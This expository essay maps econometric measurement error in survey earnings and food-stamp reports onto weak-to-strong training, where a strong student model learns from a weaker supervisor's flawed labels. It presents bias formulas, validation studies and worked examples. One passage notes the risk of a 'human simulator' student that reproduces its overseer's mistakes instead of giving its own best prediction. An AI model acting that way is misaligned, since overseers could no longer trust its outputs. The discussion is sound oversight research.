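# Classical and non-classical measurement error in outcomes as a model of supervisor mistakes

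## What is measurement error in an outcome, and how does it resemble a supervisor's mistakes?

Measurement error is the difference between the value recorded in a dataset and the true value. Econometrics, the branch of economics that develops statistical methods, has long studied it, focusing largely on which variable contains the error and whether the error follows a pattern. An outcome is the quantity that a study tries to explain. If the error in an outcome is unrelated to the explanatory factors, estimates of their effects are noisier but still right on average. If the error rises or falls with those factors, the estimates are wrong on average, and collecting more data does not correct them.

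A similar division matters in machine learning when a model learns from imperfect labels. The supervisor, a person or a weaker AI model, labels each training example, and some of the labels are wrong. A stronger model, the student, trains on these labels. It may average the mistakes away or learn them along with the task, and the econometric result offers a way to predict which will happen.

### Earnings, schooling and a wrong pay figure

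Suppose an economist wants to know how much more people earn for each extra year of school. She collects both figures for many people and fits the straight line that best predicts earnings from schooling. Earnings are the outcome, schooling is the regressor, and the slope of the line is the coefficient. Her estimate will miss the true coefficient. Bias is the difference between the true coefficient and the average estimate she would get if she repeated the study with new samples. Precision is how closely those estimates would cluster, and it is usually measured by the standard error. A larger sample improves precision but does not reduce the bias that measurement error causes.

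The pay figures in such a study often come from a survey, and people misreport their pay. If Y is a person's true pay and S is the pay they report, the error is e = S − Y, which is positive when the report is too high.

Economists can observe e directly only when they have both figures for the same people, a group called a validation sample. Thurow (2025), in *Characterizing Measurement Error in the German Socio-Economic Panel*, built one by linking answers in a large German household survey to the pay that employers reported for social security purposes. Thurow treats the employer records as the truth, which is common practice, though some Swedish and British studies have found survey answers more reliable than official records.

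On average, people in the sample understated their pay by about 7 percent, but this had little effect on the schooling coefficient. With age, sex, region and other characteristics held constant, an extra year of education went with 4.20 percent more pay in the employer records and 4.33 percent more in the survey answers. The 0.13-point difference is the amount by which the reporting error rises with each extra year of education. The understatement common to everyone lowers the regression line without changing its slope. The regression explained 63 percent of the variation in the survey answers, compared with 67 percent in the employer records.

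### Why error in a regressor is a different problem

Now put the error in the schooling figure and leave earnings correct. Pure noise does damage here. The people with the most recorded schooling include some whose record is too high by accident, and their earnings match their true, lower schooling. At the bottom of the scale the accidents run the other way. Recorded schooling therefore spreads people out more than true schooling does, while their earnings stay where they were, and the fitted line comes out too flat. When the noise is unrelated to everything else, a large sample gives

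estimated coefficient = true coefficient × Var(true schooling) / [Var(true schooling) + Var(noise)].

If true schooling has variance 3 and the noise in measuring it has variance 1, the estimated return is 0.75 times the true return, so a true return of 8 percent a year is estimated as 6 percent. Economists call this shrinkage attenuation. Hausman (2001), in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, cites a review by the economist David Card in which the shrinkage for returns to schooling is often between 25 and 33 percent.

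Noise in the outcome has no such effect. Among people with the same schooling, reports that are too high and reports that are too low cancel out, so average reported pay at each level of schooling stays correct. According to Hausman, the noise only adds to the scatter already around the line, which makes the coefficient less precise.

Writers often conflate error in an outcome with error in a predictor. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) says that random error "typically attenuates estimated relationships" and illustrates this with a simulation in which the slope falls from 0.49 to 0.29, but the noise in that simulation is in the predictor. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) also describes classical error as attenuating coefficients, without distinguishing the two cases. Classical error in an outcome lowers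 a correlation, because a correlation depends on the total scatter of both variables, but it does not bias the slope. The confusion may arise partly because outcome error is less familiar. According to *Nonclassical Measurement Error in the Outcome Variable* (2020), it has received much less attention than error in regressors.

A supervisor's label plays the role of the outcome, so mistakes in it don't cause this kind of attenuation, though yes-or-no labels bring back a form of shrinkage for a separate reason. A student's inputs can also be noisy, as when it reads a garbled transcript, and this noise flattens the fitted line. An economist estimating the true effect of the transcript's content would count the flatter line as bias. But if the student will face equally garbled transcripts in use, that line is the best linear prediction from what it can see.

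### Training a strong model on weak labels

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studied fallible supervisors experimentally. The team, at OpenAI, was concerned with future AI systems whose output people could not fully check, such as a million lines of complicated code. Human labels for such work would be unreliable. No such system existed yet, so the team used a small model in place of the human and a larger one in place of the future system.

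The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers for some task, then have it label a fresh set of examples. These are the weak labels, mistakes included.
2. Train a larger model on the weak labels. This is the student.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of what the larger model can do on the task when nothing is wrong with its labels.

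The experimenters need correct answers for the first and third steps and for scoring. People supervising a system beyond their understanding would have no correct answers to score it with.

To summarize a result, Burns and colleagues use the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy).

Say the supervisor gets 60 percent of test cases right, the ceiling model 80 percent and the student 72 percent. The student has closed 12 of the 20 points between them, so PGR is 0.6. PGR would be 0 if the student only matched its supervisor and 1 if it reached the ceiling. Across 22 language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a supervisor at the level of the much smaller GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap. Students did much worse at predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, where Burns and colleagues usually saw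 them recover around 10 percent.

Students usually beat their supervisors, which needs explaining because training rewards the student only for matching the weak labels. The student could match them by learning the task, but it could match them even better by learning to predict the supervisor, including the supervisor's characteristic mistakes. Burns and colleagues link this danger to earlier theoretical work on the "human simulator", a model that outputs what a person would say instead of its own best prediction. They add that with unlimited training data, simply fitting the weak labels should lead to perfect imitation and a PGR of zero.

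That last claim depends on the small model and the large one reading the same examples, so that the student can also detect whatever in the text misled the supervisor. A supervisor might instead answer correctly except when a hidden coin flip, with the same odds on every example, nudges its numerical score up or down. No amount of data would let a student reproduce those nudges, because its inputs contain no information about the coin flip. It would learn the average score for each kind of example, and the nudges would cancel. Noise in pay reports cancels in the same way, so it doesn't bias the schooling coefficient.

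### The correspondence

The table pairs the parts of the two problems.

| Regression with an outcome measured badly | Training on a supervisor's labels |
|---|---|
| True earnings, Y | Correct answer for the case, Y |
| Reported earnings, S | Weak label, S |
| Reporting error, e = S − Y | Label error, e = S − Y |
| Regressors such as schooling, X | Student inputs, X |
| What the respondent goes by: a payslip, a memory | Supervisor's cues, Z |
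| Bias in a coefficient | Supervisor error that the student learns |
| Larger standard errors | More labels needed for the same accuracy |

The supervisor's cues are the evidence it uses to choose a label, and the student may or may not see that evidence. In the OpenAI experiments, the supervisor and the student see the same text, so Z and X are the same. But a doctor who examines patients before labeling their scans has cues that a student trained only on the scans lacks.

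As for the last row, the square of a standard error is proportional to the variance of the scatter around the line divided by the number of cases. If label noise doubles that variance, twice as many labels restore the original precision. But no number of additional labels from the same supervisor will remove the bias in the row above.

A regression gives coefficients and a student gives predictions, so the two sides need a common quantity. The conditional mean serves, written E[S|X]: the average weak label among all cases with the same inputs. A sufficiently flexible student with enough data and a suitable training objective learns it. Because S = Y + e, it splits in two:

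E[S|X] = E[Y|X] + E[e|X].

The first term is the best prediction of the truth from the inputs. The second is the part of the supervisor's error that the inputs can predict, which the student learns. Real students train on limited data and start from what they learned in pretraining, so they can depart from this benchmark in either direction.

Nobody appears to have published this comparison for weak-to-strong training. In machine learning, Burns and colleagues come close. They describe their weak models' errors as "instance-dependent", meaning that the errors vary with the example, and as harder to deal with than uniform noise. In statistics, several recent papers apply measurement-error theory to labels that language models write for researchers. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) defines the error exactly as above and works through an example in which a model's outputs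 are slightly too high when it simulates one political group and slightly too low when it simulates the other. The errors average zero, but they shift the estimated difference between the groups.

*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) shows with real data that language models labeling online comments tend to mistake the word "you" for a sign of toxicity. Replies deep in a thread address someone more often, so under one model's labels toxicity rises by 0.93 percentage points with each level of depth, while under human raters' labels it falls slightly. Errors that are the same at every depth could only have shrunk the pattern. These cases are close parallels, but their labels are used in a research estimate, not to train a second model. Extending the comparison to a student model means combining arguments from two literatures, and the result has to be tested wherever a neural network might behave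 differently from a regression.

### Two senses of "classical"

Econometricians call measurement error classical when it has no pattern, but they differ on what that requires. Bound, Brown and Mathiowetz (2001), in *Measurement error in survey data*, give the usual assumption that the error is uncorrelated with the true value of the variable, with the true values of the other variables in the model, and with any errors in measuring those. *Causal Inference with a Hidden Treatment* (2024) requires the error to be fully independent of the true value and to average zero. In the strong textbook sense, classical error is independent of both the true value and the regressors, so knowing them gives no information about the error's direction, size or spread. Error that is related to either one is non-classical.

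Some papers assume less about the error. *Breakdown Reliability for Saturated Fixed-Effect Inference* (2026) uses "weakly classical" for error that averages zero at every true value, though its spread may vary with that value. *Double Machine Learning with Mismeasured High-Dimensional Controls* (2024) uses the same name for a condition on averages. Both papers concern errors in regressors. A student also needs a condition on averages, but in its case the average label error must be the same at every value of the student's inputs. We will call such error classical relative to the inputs.

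This condition is weaker than the textbook one, which requires independence. Suppose graduates round their monthly pay to the nearest 500 euros and everyone else rounds to the nearest 50. Schooling then predicts the size of the error, so the error isn't independent of schooling. But rounding up and rounding down still roughly balance at each level of schooling, so the average report is about right.

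Or suppose that one worker in ten, at every level of schooling, received a 1,000-euro bonus this month and forgot to count it. The error depends on the truth, since the bonus raises true pay and leaves reported pay unchanged. But the average error is −100 euros at every level of schooling, so the line keeps its slope and sits 100 euros too low. Researchers can measure this offset with a modest validation sample and remove it.

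If the regression also includes whether each person's employer pays bonuses, the estimated pay advantage of working for one that does is too small, because the average error differs between the two kinds of employer. The survey answers are the same as before, but their error is harmful relative to the new set of inputs.

In Thurow's regressions, replacing employer records with survey answers barely changes the coefficient on education but nearly eliminates the one on nationality. In the employer records, German nationals earn 2.2 percent more than comparable foreign nationals. In the survey answers, the difference is 0.25 percent, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

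## When does error in the outcome bias a regression, and when does it only add noise?

In the same regression, the German survey answers gave nearly the right coefficient on education, but the coefficient on nationality almost disappeared. A short derivation from the formula for a fitted slope explains the difference.

### The bias formula

We measure every variable as a deviation from its average, so the intercept drops out. Suppose the true outcome is Y = βX + u, where β is the true coefficient and u is everything else that affects the outcome, and u is uncorrelated with X. The survey answer, or weak label, is S = Y + e, where e is the error.

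1. Least squares, the standard way to fit a line, computes the slope of S on X as Cov(X, S) / Var(X), the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of X.
2. Replace S with Y + e. The covariance of X with a sum equals the sum of the covariances, so the slope of S on X equals the slope of Y on X plus the slope of e on X.
3. Replace Y with βX + u. The slope of Y on X becomes β + Cov(X, u) / Var(X). As Sørensen (2025) shows in *Bias of the OLS estimator when the regressor is measured with error*, the second part shrinks to zero as the sample grows.
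4. In a large sample, this leaves

slope of S on X = β + Cov(X, e) / Var(X).

The bias is the slope from a regression of the error on the regressor. An economist with a validation sample can run that regression to estimate the bias.

Step 2 is arithmetic, so it holds in every sample, which is why Thurow's figures add up. The nationality gap falls from 2.21 percent in the employer records to 0.25 percent in the survey answers because German nationals' reporting error is 1.96 points lower.

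With several regressors, the bias in each coefficient equals that regressor's coefficient in a regression of the error on the full set. Leaving a regressor out can move bias from its coefficient to another. Suppose that people in cities overstate their pay, people elsewhere do not, and schooling does not affect the error. A regression that includes both schooling and city residence has bias only in the city coefficient. If the economist drops city residence and city dwellers have more schooling, the overstatement biases the schooling coefficient upward.

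The formula does not include the error's variance or its relation to the true value, so an error can be large, or closely related to the true value, without biasing the slope.

### Four errors of the same size

Let β = 2 and let X and u each have variance 1, so the true outcome has variance 4 + 1 = 5. The table compares four kinds of error. In each, v is noise unrelated to anything else, with its variance chosen so that the error's total variance is 4.

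| Error | Correlation of error with truth | Slope in a large sample | Variance of scatter around the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| v (pure noise) | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| −0.5X + v | −0.22 | 1.5 | 4.75 |
| −0.2Y + v | −0.22 | 1.6 | 4.44 |
| −u + v | −0.22 | 2 | 3 |

Pure noise raises the variance of the scatter from 1 to 5 and leaves the slope at 2. Since Var(X) is 1 here, the standard error of the slope is roughly the square root of (scatter variance / number of cases). It is 0.10 with 100 correct labels and 0.22 with 100 noisy ones, and it takes 500 noisy labels to bring it back to 0.10. The share of variation that the regression explains falls from 80 to 44 percent. Hausman shows that if the regressor is noisy as well, noise in the outcome does not change the attenuation.

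The fivefold increase in the number of cases needed assumes that errors are independent across cases, but people tend to repeat theirs. In Thurow's data, one person's errors in adjacent years have a correlation of 0.40 to 0.44. When the regressor stays fixed, as schooling usually does, two answers from one person with an error correlation of 0.40 average out only as much reporting noise as 1.4 answers from different people. A supervisor that repeats one accidental mistake across many near-identical examples would likewise increase the number of examples needed.

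If the error instead falls with the regressor, as −0.5X + v does, the estimated slope converges to 1.5, which is 0.5 below the true value. A larger sample only narrows the confidence interval around that wrong value. With 10,000 cases, the 95 percent interval runs from about 1.46 to 1.54. With more than 19 cases, the bias contributes more than sampling noise to the mean squared error of the slope estimate. Yet X explains only 0.25 of the measurement error's variance of 4, or about 6 percent. An economist who looked only at the size of the errors could not distinguish this label from the one with pure noise.

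The error −0.2Y + v is mean-reverting, meaning that people with high true values report too little and people with low ones report too much. Substituting for Y gives S = 0.8Y + v = 1.6X + 0.8u + v, so the slope is 1.6. In general, as Thurow derives, an error of δY + v turns β into (1 + δ)β. Every coefficient shrinks by the same proportion, so a student trained on such labels would understate the differences between cases but rank them correctly. Anyone who knew δ could rescale the student's predictions to correct them.

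In the last row, the respondent leaves out exactly the part of the truth that X does not predict, so S = 2X + v and the slope is right. A supervisor that reports its best guess can make errors of this kind, depending on what evidence it has. The error reduces precision less than pure noise does. It has the same variance as the two errors that bias the slope, and the same correlation with the truth, −0.22. A negative correlation between error and truth, which many validation studies report, is therefore not enough to show that a coefficient is biased.

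### How unrelated must the error be?

In a linear regression, error in the outcome affects the slope only through its covariance with the regressor, so the slope is unbiased if the error and the regressor are uncorrelated. Zero correlation is not enough for a flexible student, which learns the conditional mean E[S|X] and with it any pattern in the average error E[e|X], linear or curved.

Suppose X is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the error is 0.5(X² − 1), so reports are too high at both ends and too low in the middle. The error averages zero, and it is uncorrelated with X because the excess at one end offsets the excess at the other. The fitted line therefore keeps its slope of 2. A flexible student, however, learns the curved error and predicts 5.5 at X = 2, where the best prediction is 4, and −0.5 at X = 0, where the best prediction is 0.

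Zero correlation between the error and X can also disappear when the mix of cases changes, even if the error does not. If the sample contained only people with positive X, the same error would rise with X throughout, and the slope would be about 3.1. Mean independence, the property that makes error classical relative to the inputs, does not depend on how common each value of X is.

Full independence also requires the spread and shape of the error to be the same at every value of X. Least squares gets the averages right without this condition. But if the noise is larger at some values of X than at others, the simple standard error formula can misstate the precision, and economists use other formulas then.

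Error that averages zero can still bias a student trained on an objective other than squared error. Take two groups of workers who all earn 3,000 euros. In the first group, nine reports in ten are 100 euros too low and the tenth is 900 too high. In the second, nine in ten are 100 too high and the tenth is 900 too low. Both groups report 3,000 on average, so a student that minimizes squared error learns the same value for both. A student that minimizes absolute error learns the median, which is 2,900 in the first group and 3,100 in the second, so it learns a 200-euro gap that does not exist.

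The scale of the outcome also matters, because the same reporting errors can leave a regression of pay unbiased but bias a regression of log pay. Studies of earnings usually use log pay because small differences in logarithms are close to percentage differences. Suppose everyone reports pay that is 300 euros too high or too low, with equal probability. In euros, the errors average zero at every level of pay. In logarithms, they average −0.047 for someone who earns 1,000 euros and −0.005 for someone who earns 3,000, because subtracting 300 euros changes the logarithm more than adding 300 does.

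### Error in one direction

Some mistakes go only one way. A reviewer who counts the bugs in computer programs will overlook some, but may rarely report one that is not there. The error is then zero or negative, so its average is negative unless the reviewer makes no mistakes.

A constant shortfall in the outcome lowers the regression line without changing its slope. But the average of a one-sided error usually grows with its spread. If the error is the absolute value of bell-curve noise centered on zero, for example, its average is about 0.8 times the standard deviation of that noise. So one-sided error that spreads out as X rises usually biases the slope. Two-sided noise can spread out in the same way without causing bias, as long as it averages zero at every value of X.

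Suppose programs contain 5 bugs per thousand lines and the reviewer catches each bug with a probability of 80 percent. The average error is then −0.2Y, and the reported count rises by 4 per thousand lines instead of 5. The algebra is the same as for mean reversion, except that the reports shrink toward zero instead of toward the average. If the reviewer also tires and catches only 60 percent of the bugs in a program of ten thousand lines, they report 30 of its 50 bugs, compared with 4 of the 5 in a program of one thousand lines. A student would learn that the count rises by 26 bugs between those two lengths, when it actually rises by 45.

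### What payroll and tax records show

Economists have compared survey answers about pay with official or company records since at least the 1980s. The best-known comparison is by Bound and Krueger (1989), in *The Extent of Measurement Error in Longitudinal Earnings Data*, the working-paper version of Bound and Krueger (1991). They linked answers from the Current Population Survey, a large American household survey, to the pay that employers had reported to Social Security for 1976 and 1977. The final sample included 2,924 men and 465 women, all heads of households with private-sector jobs.

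Social Security records left out pay above a taxable maximum, which was $16,500 in 1977, and nearly half the men had reached it. Bound and Krueger inferred the missing pay by assuming that reported and recorded log pay jointly follow a normal distribution. Among people below the maximum, 12 percent of the men and 14 percent of the women reported their recorded pay to the dollar, and more than 40 percent came within 2.5 percent of it. Other errors could be large, and for men below the maximum, error accounted for more than a quarter of the variance in reported log pay.

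*Evidence on the Validity of Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Labor Market Data* (Bound, Brown and colleagues, 1994) compared one large firm's detailed payroll records with its workers' answers to questions from another American survey, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, asked in two waves. Workers reported their annual pay fairly accurately, and their errors were again negatively correlated with true pay. Pay probably varies less within one firm than across a country. Discussing an earlier study of a single plant, Bound and Krueger point out that less variation in true pay makes the same amount of noise larger relative to the true differences.

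A third American comparison, *Measurement Error in Earnings Data in the Health and Retirement Study*, matched older workers' answers about their 1991 pay to W-2 forms, on which employers report annual wages to the tax authorities. The table compares its results with those of Bound and Krueger and of Thurow, whose correlations come from up to 13,887 people. The last column gives the bias in the schooling coefficient in log points multiplied by 100, which are close to percentage points.

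| Study | Correlation of error with recorded pay | Slope of the error on schooling |
|---|---|---|
| Bound and Krueger, men | Stronger than −0.40 in both years | 0.0 per year of schooling for 1976, −0.2 for 1977 |
| Bound and Krueger, women | Close to zero | +1.2 per year of schooling for 1976, −0.1 for 1977 |
| Health and Retirement Study | Negative | +7.1 for a college degree, compared with dropping out of high school |
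| Thurow | −0.29 to −0.33 | +0.13 per year of schooling |

The two columns can differ widely, as they do for men in the Current Population Survey. The men's covariances imply a δ of about −0.2, so reported pay rises by about 8 percent for every extra 10 percent of true pay. If the reports understated all pay differences by the same proportion, the schooling coefficient would shrink by a fifth. A true return of 7 percent a year would appear as 5.6 percent, and the error would fall by 1.4 points with each year of schooling. Bound and Krueger estimated changes in the error of 0.0 and −0.2 points per year of schooling, with standard errors of 0.2 and 0.3. So the reports seem to have understated mainly the pay differences among men with the same schooling.

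That is close to the harmless error −u + v. A 1995 study by Pischke, which Thurow describes, suggests a plausible reason. Pay has a lasting part and a temporary part, and Pischke hypothesizes that people underreport temporary changes that do not stand out to them. Schooling predicts the lasting part well but predicts little about who worked unusual overtime last year, so the schooling coefficient hardly changes when people forget the overtime.

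The women's errors had almost no correlation with true pay, but they were more closely related than the men's to personal characteristics such as schooling, age, race and region. These characteristics explained between 5 and 9 percent of the variance of the women's errors, compared with 1 to 2 percent for the men's. Errors related to these characteristics bias their coefficients in a regression, even when the errors are unrelated to true pay. The individual estimates are rough because these regressions included only 425 women, and the schooling slope found for 1976 had vanished by 1977.

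Bound and Krueger concluded that the errors cause little bias when pay is the outcome, because the estimated bias for each worker characteristic was small compared with that characteristic's usual effect on earnings. There were exceptions even among the men. Relative to their records, men who had never married reported 5 to 6 percent more than other men did, so a regression with reported pay as the outcome would understate how much more married men earn. The 1977 estimate of this reporting difference is imprecise.

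In the Health and Retirement Study, survey answers overstated the earnings payoff to a college degree by 0.071 log points, or roughly 7 percentage points. Mean-reverting reports should have understated it, because college graduates earn more. The error had little correlation with the other standard determinants of earnings. We therefore can't safely infer even the direction of a bias from the correlation between the error and the true outcome.

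The covariances in Thurow's figures imply a δ of about −0.07 to −0.08, so uniform shrinkage would reduce every coefficient by 7 or 8 percent. The coefficient on marginal employment, a German category of very low-paid jobs, does shrink by 8 percent, from −1.81 log points in the records to −1.66 in the survey answers. But the education coefficient rises by 3 percent, and the gap between men and women widens from 30.2 to 31.5 log points. Among men, the survey answers halve the nationality gap and enlarge the gap between east and west.

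The pattern is uneven partly because much of the mean reversion comes from the lowest-paid workers. When Thurow divides the German workers into twenty groups by recorded pay, the lowest two overstate their pay by about 10 percent on average, and the others tend to understate theirs. According to Thurow, Bollinger reanalyzed Bound and Krueger's data in 1998 and also traced most of the mean reversion to a few low earners who greatly overstated their pay. This error will bias the coefficient on a regressor that separates very low-paid jobs from the rest, which years of schooling do much less sharply.

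The characteristics in Thurow's regression explain 8 percent of the variance of the reporting error, which has a standard deviation of 0.17 log points, so the predictable part of the error has a standard deviation of about 0.05. A student, here a linear model trained to predict pay from the survey answers, would learn this predictable part. The reporting error would therefore typically put its predictions off by about 5 percent in either direction, in addition to the 7 percent understatement that everyone shares. That is tolerable for many purposes, but not for measuring the nationality gap.

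Mean reversion is not universal either. Bingley and Martinello's 2014 study, which Thurow also summarizes, compared Danish answers with official registers and found income errors that looked classical. The samples differ in ways that could matter. Bound and Krueger could link only about half of the eligible household heads to a Social Security record, and then dropped workers in jobs that usually bring tips. Thurow's study relies on respondents who consented to the linkage, who differed from those who refused. The 2001 handbook chapter by Bound and colleagues notes that validation studies usually rely on a separate convenience sample for which records were fairly easy to get. An error pattern found in such a sample may not hold for the people in the main survey.

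### When the records are wrong too

All these comparisons treat the record as the truth. If the record is R = Y + r, where r is the record's error, then the computed survey error is S − R = e − r. Suppose the survey answers are perfect and r is pure noise. People whose records are too high by accident will seem to have high pay and to have understated it. The computed error then has a negative covariance with recorded pay, equal to minus the variance of r, so perfect answers look mean-reverting.

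Bound and Krueger considered this possibility and replied that the women's errors show no such correlation, and that there is no obvious reason why Social Security would keep better records for women than for men. Restricting the sample to men with a single employer, whose records should be the most complete, did not change the results much.

Their own figures don't rule out the objection, however. When they regressed the men's recorded pay on their reported pay, the slopes were 1.02 for 1976 and 0.97 for 1977. The German data give slopes between 1.01 and 1.02. Accurate answers and noisy records would produce a slope of 1, but so would respondents who report their best guess, so the slopes don't show which source is at fault.

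Kapteyn and Ypma made this objection in 2007 using Swedish data. According to Thurow, they found large errors in the official figures, caused by linking respondents to the wrong records, and judged the survey answers more reliable. Their model did not show mean reversion, and neither did two later studies that built on it with Swedish and British data. These models allow for error in both sources, but they must assume particular shapes for the errors. Thurow adds that some results in work by Jenkins and Rios-Avila depended on the share of cases the analyst initially assumes to be free of error.

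The objection matters less for bias in a coefficient than for mean reversion. Regressing S − R on schooling is a regression with a mismeasured outcome. If the noise in the records is unrelated to schooling, it makes the estimated bias less precise but does not shift it. Bound and Krueger's finding of little bias on schooling could therefore hold even if their finding of mean reversion did not.

Wrong links are a bigger problem. If 3 percent of respondents, chosen at random, are linked to the record of some other random worker, every coefficient in the record-based regression shrinks by 3 percent, and even perfect survey answers will seem to overstate the coefficients. That alone could explain why the German coefficient for a year of education is 4.20 percent in the records and 4.33 percent in the survey answers. It could not explain the result for marginal employment, where the coefficient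 is larger in the records than in the answers. Thurow also removed the roughly 1 percent of cases in which the two figures differed by more than 150 percent of recorded pay, which should have eliminated some of the wrong links.

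## Can a yes-or-no label have classical error?

Most weak labels are binary, such as whether a program contains a bug or whether a comment is toxic. We can write yes as 1 and no as 0. If the truth is 1, the label can only be right or too low, so the error is 0 or −1. If the truth is 0, the error is 0 or +1. Unless the supervisor makes no mistakes, the error is negatively related to the truth, so it cannot be classical in the textbook sense.

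Economists credit this point to Dennis Aigner's 1973 work on regressions with a binary regressor. *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels* (Christensen, Gonçalves and Perron, 2026) applies it to regressors that AI classifiers generate. It also holds for outcomes, because it depends only on the values that the error can take. As with pay, though, the effect on a student depends on how the average error changes with the student's inputs.

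### The same error rates for every input

A binary supervisor has a false-positive rate, a, which is the share of true noes it labels yes, and a false-negative rate, b, which is the share of true yeses it labels no. Suppose both rates are the same at every value of the student's inputs. Statisticians call this non-differential misclassification. It means the inputs don't help predict the label once the true answer is known. This can happen when the supervisor and student look at separate evidence.

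The average of a label that is 0 or 1 is the share of yeses, and yes labels come from two kinds of case:

1. Among cases with inputs X, a share P(Y=1|X) are true yeses. The supervisor labels a fraction 1 − b of them yes.
2. The remaining share, 1 − P(Y=1|X), are true noes. The supervisor labels a fraction a of them yes.

Adding the two gives

E[S|X] = a + (1 − a − b) · P(Y=1|X).

Suppose that 20 percent of short programs and 40 percent of long ones contain a bug, and that a = b = 0.1. The supervisor reports bugs in 26 percent of short programs and 42 percent of long ones, so the gap is 16 points instead of 20. Mistakes raise the reported rate more for short programs because a larger share of them are bug-free and can be wrongly flagged, and a smaller share have bugs that can be missed.

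Every difference shrinks by the same factor, here 0.8. The algebra is the same as for the mean-reverting pay reports, with δ = −(a + b). The average error, a − (a + b) · P(Y=1|X), changes with the inputs whenever the true rate does, so the error is not classical relative to the inputs either. The noise also reduces precision, so distinguishing long programs from short ones takes about 1.7 times as many labels as it would with correct labels, for the same reliability.

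The two groups keep their order as long as a + b is below 1. At exactly 1, the supervisor is equally likely to say yes whether the true answer is yes or no, and above 1 the order reverses. Even a supervisor that misses 90 percent of the buggy programs keeps a + b below 1 if it never flags a bug-free one.

### Error rates that vary with the inputs

The formula also holds when a and b depend on X, which makes the misclassification differential. But then the differences no longer all shrink by the same factor. In the table, the supervisor's error rates on short programs stay at 0.1, and only its rates on long programs change.

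| Error rates on long programs | Short programs labeled buggy | Long programs labeled buggy | Gap (true gap: 20 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.1, b = 0.1 | 26% | 42% | 16 |
| a = 0.3, b = 0.1 | 26% | 54% | 28 |
| a = 0.1, b = 0.5 | 26% | 26% | 0 |
| a = 0.1, b = 0.7 | 26% | 18% | −8 |

If the supervisor misses half the bugs in long programs, the gap disappears, even though the supervisor still labels 74 percent of long programs correctly. If it misses 70 percent, long programs look safer than short ones, and a + b is 0.8 for long programs and 0.2 for short ones. A sum below 1 therefore guarantees the correct order only when the error rates are the same for both groups.

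*Misclassification in Binary Choice Models* (Meyer and Mittag, 2014 working paper; revised version published in 2017) derives the matching result for a linear regression. The bias in an input's coefficient depends on the input values at which false positives and false negatives occur. Other things equal, false positives at high values raise the coefficient, and false negatives at high values lower it.

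The mistakes can also cancel. A supervisor that cannot recognize a bug but knows how common bugs are might label a random 20 percent of short programs and a random 40 percent of long ones as buggy. The gap is then exactly right, because the error has the harmless form −u + v described earlier for pay. A yes-or-no label can therefore have error that is classical relative to the inputs, though never in the textbook sense. With equal numbers of short and long programs, these labels are only 60 percent accurate, but the 90 percent accurate labels in the table's top row give the wrong gap. Small changes in the labeling rates can upset the cancellation, and Meyer and Mittag call the cases without bias "knife-edge".

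### Why logit and probit go wrong

Researchers often model a binary outcome with logit or probit, which fit an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton (1998), in *Misclassification of the dependent variable in a discrete-response setting*, showed that misclassification makes both methods inconsistent, meaning that their coefficients converge to wrong values as the sample grows. This happens even when error rates are uniform, because the share of yes labels then levels off at a on one side and 1 − b on the other, while the standard curve levels off at 0 and 1 whatever its coefficients.

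Logit assumes that the log-odds, log[P/(1 − P)], are linear in the inputs. With a = b = 0.1, a rise in the true probability from 50 to 60 percent raises the true log-odds by 0.41 and the labels' log-odds by 0.32, about 20 percent less. A rise from 50 to 99 percent raises the true log-odds by 4.60 and the labels' log-odds by only 2.11, 54 percent less. The bias in a logit coefficient therefore depends on which cases the sample contains as well as on the error rates.

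According to Hausman, simulations in the 1998 article produced substantial bias with as little as 2 percent misclassification. This can happen when the outcome is uncommon. If one kind of program crashes 0.1 percent of the time and another 1 percent, the true rates differ tenfold, but with a = b = 0.02 the labeled rates are 2.1 and 3.0 percent.

Hausman and colleagues proposed estimating a and b together with the coefficients, which is possible without a validation sample if a + b is below 1. Their estimates for job changes in the Current Population Survey implied that 6 percent of people who kept their jobs were recorded as having changed them, and that 31 percent of actual changes were missed. Correcting for these errors changed many of the coefficients by large amounts. A second method, which relies on the ranking of cases instead of assuming a particular S-shaped curve, estimated the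 rates at 4 and 40 percent.

A flexible student is not restricted to a standard logit curve in its inputs, so it can learn that the share of yes labels levels off at a and 1 − b. It therefore avoids this extra distortion, but the probabilities it learns are still shrunken.

### Food stamps in surveys and in official records

Meyer and Mittag measured these biases in real survey answers about food stamps, an American program that helps poor households buy food. They linked two surveys, the 2001 American Community Survey and the Current Population Survey for 2002 to 2005, to official records from Illinois and Maryland. The samples contained 5,945 and 2,791 households with incomes below twice the poverty line.

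False positives were rare, at 2.4 percent in the American Community Survey and 3.3 percent in the Current Population Survey. False negatives were much more common. Among households that received food stamps, 26 percent in the first survey and 39 percent in the second did not report them. In *Errors in Survey Reporting and Imputation and Their Effects on Estimates*, Meyer, Mittag and Goerge found that between 23 and 50 percent of recipient households in three surveys failed to report.

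Meyer and Mittag then regressed receipt on income relative to the poverty line, on whether the head of the household was at least 50, and on whether the household lived in Maryland. To isolate the effect of uniform error rates, they also randomly flipped answers in the official records at the rates found in each survey. The table gives the bias in each coefficient as a percentage of its value in the official records. The last column shows the result of dividing the survey coefficients by 1 − a − b, the right correction for uniform rates.

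| Coefficient | Random flips | Actual survey answers | Survey answers after uniform correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Community Survey, income | −28% | +6% | +47% |
| American Community Survey, age | −29% | −10% | +25% |
| Current Population Survey, income | −42% | −9% | +58% |
| Current Population Survey, age | −42% | −22% | +35% |
| Current Population Survey, Maryland | −43% | −25% | +31% |

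The random flips shrank the coefficients by almost exactly a + b, which is 28 percent in the American Community Survey and 42 percent in the Current Population Survey. The real mistakes biased the coefficients less, because their relation to household characteristics offset much of the shrinkage. That would happen, for instance, if the poorest recipients reported their benefits more often than better-off recipients did. The table omits the Maryland coefficient from the American Community Survey because it was too close to zero for a percentage to mean much.

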